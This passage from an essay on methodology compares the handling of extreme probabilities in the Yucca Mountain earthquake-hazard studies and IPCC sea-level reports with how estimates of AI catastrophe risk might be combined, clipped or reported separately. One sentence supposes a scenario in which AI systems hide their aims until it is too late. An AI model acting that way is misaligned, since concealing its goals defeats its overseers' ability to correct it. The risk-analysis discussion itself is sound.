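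However, a floor that hardly affects the mean can still determine the decision of someone who relies on one theory. The $20 billion safety rule in the earlier example was worth its cost at any risk above 0.04%, so a 1% floor would commit even the most confident skeptic to supporting it, whatever her own estimate of the risk.

Where the analyst clips also matters. If she limits each node to between 1% and 90%, the four nodes that follow the building of superintelligence give at most 66%, but two nodes at 1% still give 0.01%. This seemingly even-handed limit would therefore exclude near-certain doom but allow near-zero risk.

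The basic objection is that 1% and 90% are round numbers that don't come from anything known about AI. Seismologists faced the same objection in Nevada and found a better way to set a limit.

### The strongest shaking that rock can carry

The U.S. government chose Yucca Mountain to bury its most radioactive waste. Analysts wanted to cover events with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in 10,000 years, or about 1 in 100 million each year. *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened when analysts extended a 1998 hazard study to events that rare.

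| Yearly probability | Peak acceleration on the mean curve | Peak velocity on the mean curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

No instrument has ever recorded shaking as strong as the higher figures, and most qualified seismologists thought it physically impossible. The equations produced these figures because each model predicted a typical level of shaking and a spread around it with no upper limit, so the models always gave stronger shaking at lower probabilities.

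Hanks and colleagues reject the option of cutting off the spread at two or three standard deviations, because they know of no analysis that justifies it and because the records of past earthquakes show no such cutoff. Instead, the Department of Energy paid $1 million a year for a five-year research program to find out how strongly the ground could shake.

Rock breaks or deforms under enough stress, which limits how much shaking it can carry. In *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007) looked for the strongest shaking that any physically possible rupture could produce at the site. In their extreme case, an earthquake on the fault at the foot of the mountain released nearly all the stress there and moved the ground surface by 15 meters, more than twice as far as any known earthquake of that type. The peak velocity was 5.8 m/s if the rock behaved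 like a perfect spring and 3.6 m/s if it yielded. The mean curve from 1998 passes the lower limit at a yearly probability of about 1 in 3 million, so if that limit is right, the stronger shaking on the rest of the curve is impossible.

The limits are themselves uncertain. Duan and Day (2010), in *Sensitivity Study of Physical Limits on Ground Motion at Yucca Mountain*, found that the peak velocity depends on the shape of the fault at depth and the strength of the shallow rock. Andrews and colleagues mention that the porous rock might also compact and absorb some of the energy, a possibility they had not investigated. Geologists can help answer these questions by drilling, but drilling can't determine the right number of standard deviations.

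### What had not happened at Yucca Mountain

The researchers also looked for evidence that extreme shaking had never occurred there. Some of the rock at the level of the repository is full of cavities that gas left when the rock cooled more than 12 million years ago. The cavities take up about a fifth of this rock and weaken it. Strong shaking would have visibly damaged the weakened rock, but it is undamaged.

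In one of Hanks and colleagues' calculations, the 1998 mean curve implied a 4.5-in-a-million chance of such damage each year. Over 12 million years that would mean about 54 damaging earthquakes, and the chance of none, (1 − 0.0000045)^12,000,000, is practically zero. They had to divide the hazard by 18 before the cavities had even a 5% chance of surviving. A precarious rock on the mountainside, nicknamed Matt Cubed, required dividing it by 21 to 30. These rocks showed that the mean curve was too high even at yearly probabilities of around 1 in 5,000, which the limits on rock strength could not have shown.

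A balanced rock is evidence about earthquake hazard only for the time since it became unstable. If the rocks have been precarious for 15,000 years rather than 70,000, they constrain the hazard much less. The same limit applies to the argument that AI risk is low because AI has not caused a catastrophe so far. For nearly all of that time, the systems were too weak to cause one, so those years provide almost no evidence about the risk from systems that could.

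An argument that limited AI risk in this way would have to identify something a machine cannot get around, and Pinker's point about experiments is a candidate. If researchers could show how many slow laboratory experiments it takes to design a weapon, they could rule out scenarios in which an AI masters biology within a week, but not those in which it takes ten years. To cut off the low end of the range, someone would have to show that a certain rate of catastrophic failure is unavoidable.

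### Dropping both ends

An extreme theory about AI may be mistaken, but its distance from the other theories isn't evidence of that. In diving, by contrast, officials discard the highest and lowest scores so that one biased judge can't decide the result. This works because all the judges watch the same dive, and a score far from the others is probably a mistake.

An analyst can treat both ends of the range alike in more than one way, and the choice can change the mean. Suppose 100 researchers give estimates that average 18.3%, as in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Twenty-five of them give figures of 1% or less, averaging 0.5% and including at least five zeros. Three say 97%, and the next two highest say 80%. If the analyst drops all estimates at or below 1% and at or above 95%, she removes 25 from one end and three from the other, and the mean rises to 21%. If she drops the five highest and the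 five lowest, the mean falls to 15%. An analyst who knew the answers in advance could choose the version that gave the result she wanted.

When most estimates are low, dropping equal numbers from each end nearly always lowers the mean, because the high estimates are much further from the rest than the low ones are. The Department of Energy had a better reason for dropping attenuation expert 5, whose model fitted the eastern records poorly. It had no reason to drop a low model as well for balance, and it did not.

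### Putting the extremes beside the mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments. In its Sixth Assessment Report, it had to decide how to present the possibility that ice sheets will collapse much faster than most models predict. Its *Summary for Policymakers* gives a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 meters by 2100 under very high emissions, relative to the 1995–2014 average. It adds that a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100, and 5 meters by 2150, "cannot be ruled out". The main chart shows this "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" as a dashed curve outside the likely range.

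*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains how the IPCC decided what to include in its likely range and what to report separately. Of its four sets of projections, the IPCC had medium confidence in the two that combined results from many ice-sheet models. It had low confidence in the other two, one from a single model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and one from a structured survey of experts. The likely range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile of the two medium-confidence sets. The dashed curve marks the highest 83rd percentile across all four sets, which the IPCC did not average.

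In 1990, 1995 and 2001 the IPCC judged a rapid loss of Antarctic ice this century unlikely and left it out of its tables. In 2007 it said it could not assess the likelihood. In 2013 it again gave a likely range for sea-level rise, with a written warning that a partial collapse could add up to several tenths of a meter. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 numbers and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. Four took the likely range to cover 90% of the probability, when the IPCC meant about two-thirds. Only one of the five cited the warning as a reason to consider higher seas. In 2021 the IPCC therefore put the warning in the chart, where readers would see it.

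An AI report could likewise give a mean for the theories that evaluators can weigh, and separately describe one scenario in which AI systems hide their aims until it is too late and another in which institutions contain every rogue system. Readers could then examine each scenario's assumptions. This would satisfy Keith, who objected to averaging theories that contradict each other.

A mean that excludes both endpoint views leaves out part of what the evaluators believe. In the example of the five theories, excluding them lowers the mean from 13.2% to 9.7%. If the evaluators really give the 99% theory a 5% chance of being right, 9.7% is too low, and a legislator who reads only the headline figure will underestimate the danger.

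The IPCC defines low-likelihood outcomes as those whose probability is low "or not well known", and the second condition justifies separate reporting. The IPCC reported the rapid ice loss separately because it could not say how likely that loss was. A theory should also be reported separately if evaluators find it defensible but can't agree on its weight within a factor of ten or so. Readers can then choose their own weight. Giving the 99% theory a weight of 1% would produce a total of 9.6%, while a weight of 20% would produce 26.7%.

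The IPCC's method of combining projections would be less useful for AI. Its high-end storyline for sea-level rise by 2100 stops near 2 meters, which a coastal planner can work with. A range that had to include both the near-zero and near-certain views of AI risk would run from 0.01% to 99%, which would add nothing to what readers already know.

### Exactly zero and exactly one

Statisticians have a separate reason to reject probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. They call it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Bayes' rule for updating on evidence is

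new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

No evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1, because the odds start at zero or infinity and stay there. The next table assumes that each new piece of evidence is independent and is 100 times as probable if the estimate points the wrong way as it would be if the estimate pointed the right way.

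| Starting estimate | After one piece of contrary evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cromwell's rule therefore excludes "impossible" and "certain" as final answers about AI, but it allows 99% and 0.01%, because evidence can still change them. It doesn't support the objection, which people sometimes make, that both figures are too certain for anyone to hold. That objection is about the arguments behind the figures.

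Some probabilities of exactly zero are harmless because they apply only within a model. At Yucca Mountain, shaking above the physical limit has a probability of zero if the limit is right. Nobody is certain of the limit, so the overall probability is still above zero, and an analyst could put limits of 3.6 and 5.8 m/s on separate branches. Landgrebe and Smith's theory could likewise give superintelligence a probability of zero on its own branch, as long as other branches have some weight.

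The NRC gives a rejected model a weight of zero. This is better read as a decision to set the model aside for now than as a belief that it has zero probability, which would break Cromwell's rule because no evidence could then bring the model back. A team can reverse the decision by reopening the study, much as the IPCC reconsidered rapid ice loss in 2007 after a series of surprising observations. Evaluators who think a theory has a 0.5% chance of being right should record 0.5%, because if the risk of catastrophe under that theory is 99%, that weight adds half a percentage point to the mean.

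### Who decides what is defensible

Studies of AI risk don't yet have an equivalent of the integration team and peer reviewers in a seismic study, and nearly everyone qualified to fill those roles has something at stake. AI companies employ many of the experts, and a finding of near-certain doom would be an argument for closing those companies. Safety organizations raise money because people think AI is dangerous. Governments may want their own countries' companies to win.

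A team that wanted a low estimate could require every theory to rest on experiments with existing systems. This would exclude most claims about superintelligence, including the claim that people could control one, while companies carried on as before. A team that wanted a high estimate could require optimists to show how people would control every possible system, and call their theories indefensible when they failed. Either team would get the estimate it wanted by choosing who has the burden of proof, and its written reasons could still look respectable.

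Evaluators can also make serious mistakes in good faith, and the two precedents went wrong in opposite directions. The IPCC left rapid ice loss out of its projections for more than a decade, although the glaciologist John Mercer had warned of a "threat of disaster" in 1978. The Yucca Mountain study was the first to use the most elaborate version of the seismic committee's method, and it took several dozen people three years, but Hanks and colleagues concluded that its mean curve significantly overstated the hazard. Although the study followed a good process, nobody had compared its models with the rocks.

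NRC notes that if the sponsor has already chosen a power plant design that can withstand a certain level of shaking, experts may be tempted to keep their hazard estimate below that level. This is one reason for hiding early hazard results from them. An AI company with a release date and a published risk limit creates the same temptation for its evaluators. They could reduce it by judging each node before anyone calculates the total.

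NRC also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people who have put a lot of work into an early position become reluctant to change it. That is a reason to treat Yudkowsky, Pinker and others who have publicly defended a position for years as proponents rather than evaluators, however much they know.

Two further precautions seem worth taking for AI. Each side's proponents could choose some of the evaluators, with the rest coming from fields such as aviation safety, where neither side has allies. The team could also publish what the mean would have been if each rejected theory had received a weight of, say, 5%. This would not be a courtesy weight, because the theory would stay out of the official result, but readers could see how much excluding it affected the mean. If the team kept rejecting theories that would have moved the mean in the same direction,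 it would need to explain why.

### Whether the stakes should count

One argument for admitting theories of doom on weaker evidence is that an error about human extinction would be worse than an error about almost anything else. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis have to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

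Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can state how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to the people who have to act. This fits a logic tree, whose weights are probabilities. If an analyst doubles the weight of the 99% theory because catastrophe would be terrible, and a legislator then multiplies the higher mean by the size of the loss, they have counted the severity of the catastrophe twice.

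Planners can use the same sea-level science and reach different decisions because their stakes differ. In a 2019 report, the IPCC advised planners to use the likely range of sea-level rise for investments that are easy to adapt, and to consider higher seas as well for critical infrastructure. California's 2018 guidance, which Kopp and colleagues describe, recommends the 83rd percentile for projects where people can tolerate some risk and an extreme scenario where they can tolerate hardly any.

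Still, Rudner's argument applies to the decision to reject a theory, because that is a yes-or-no choice. In the example, wrongly dropping a theory that puts the risk at 99% and deserved a weight of 0.5% lowers the expected loss by about $450 billion, while wrongly dropping a theory of the same weight that puts the risk at 0.01% raises it by only about $70 billion. So when evaluators can't decide whether a theory of doom is barely credible, it makes sense to keep it at the small weight they think it has. But they should treat doubtful theories of safety the same way, since people could also die from needless delay if AI would have cured diseases.

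The stakes also affect how much work a theory deserves. At Yucca Mountain, the danger of the waste was the reason for calculating probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million, and for spending $5 million on more research when the answers looked wrong. The stakes did not determine the result of that research, which found a lower hazard than the 1998 study had.
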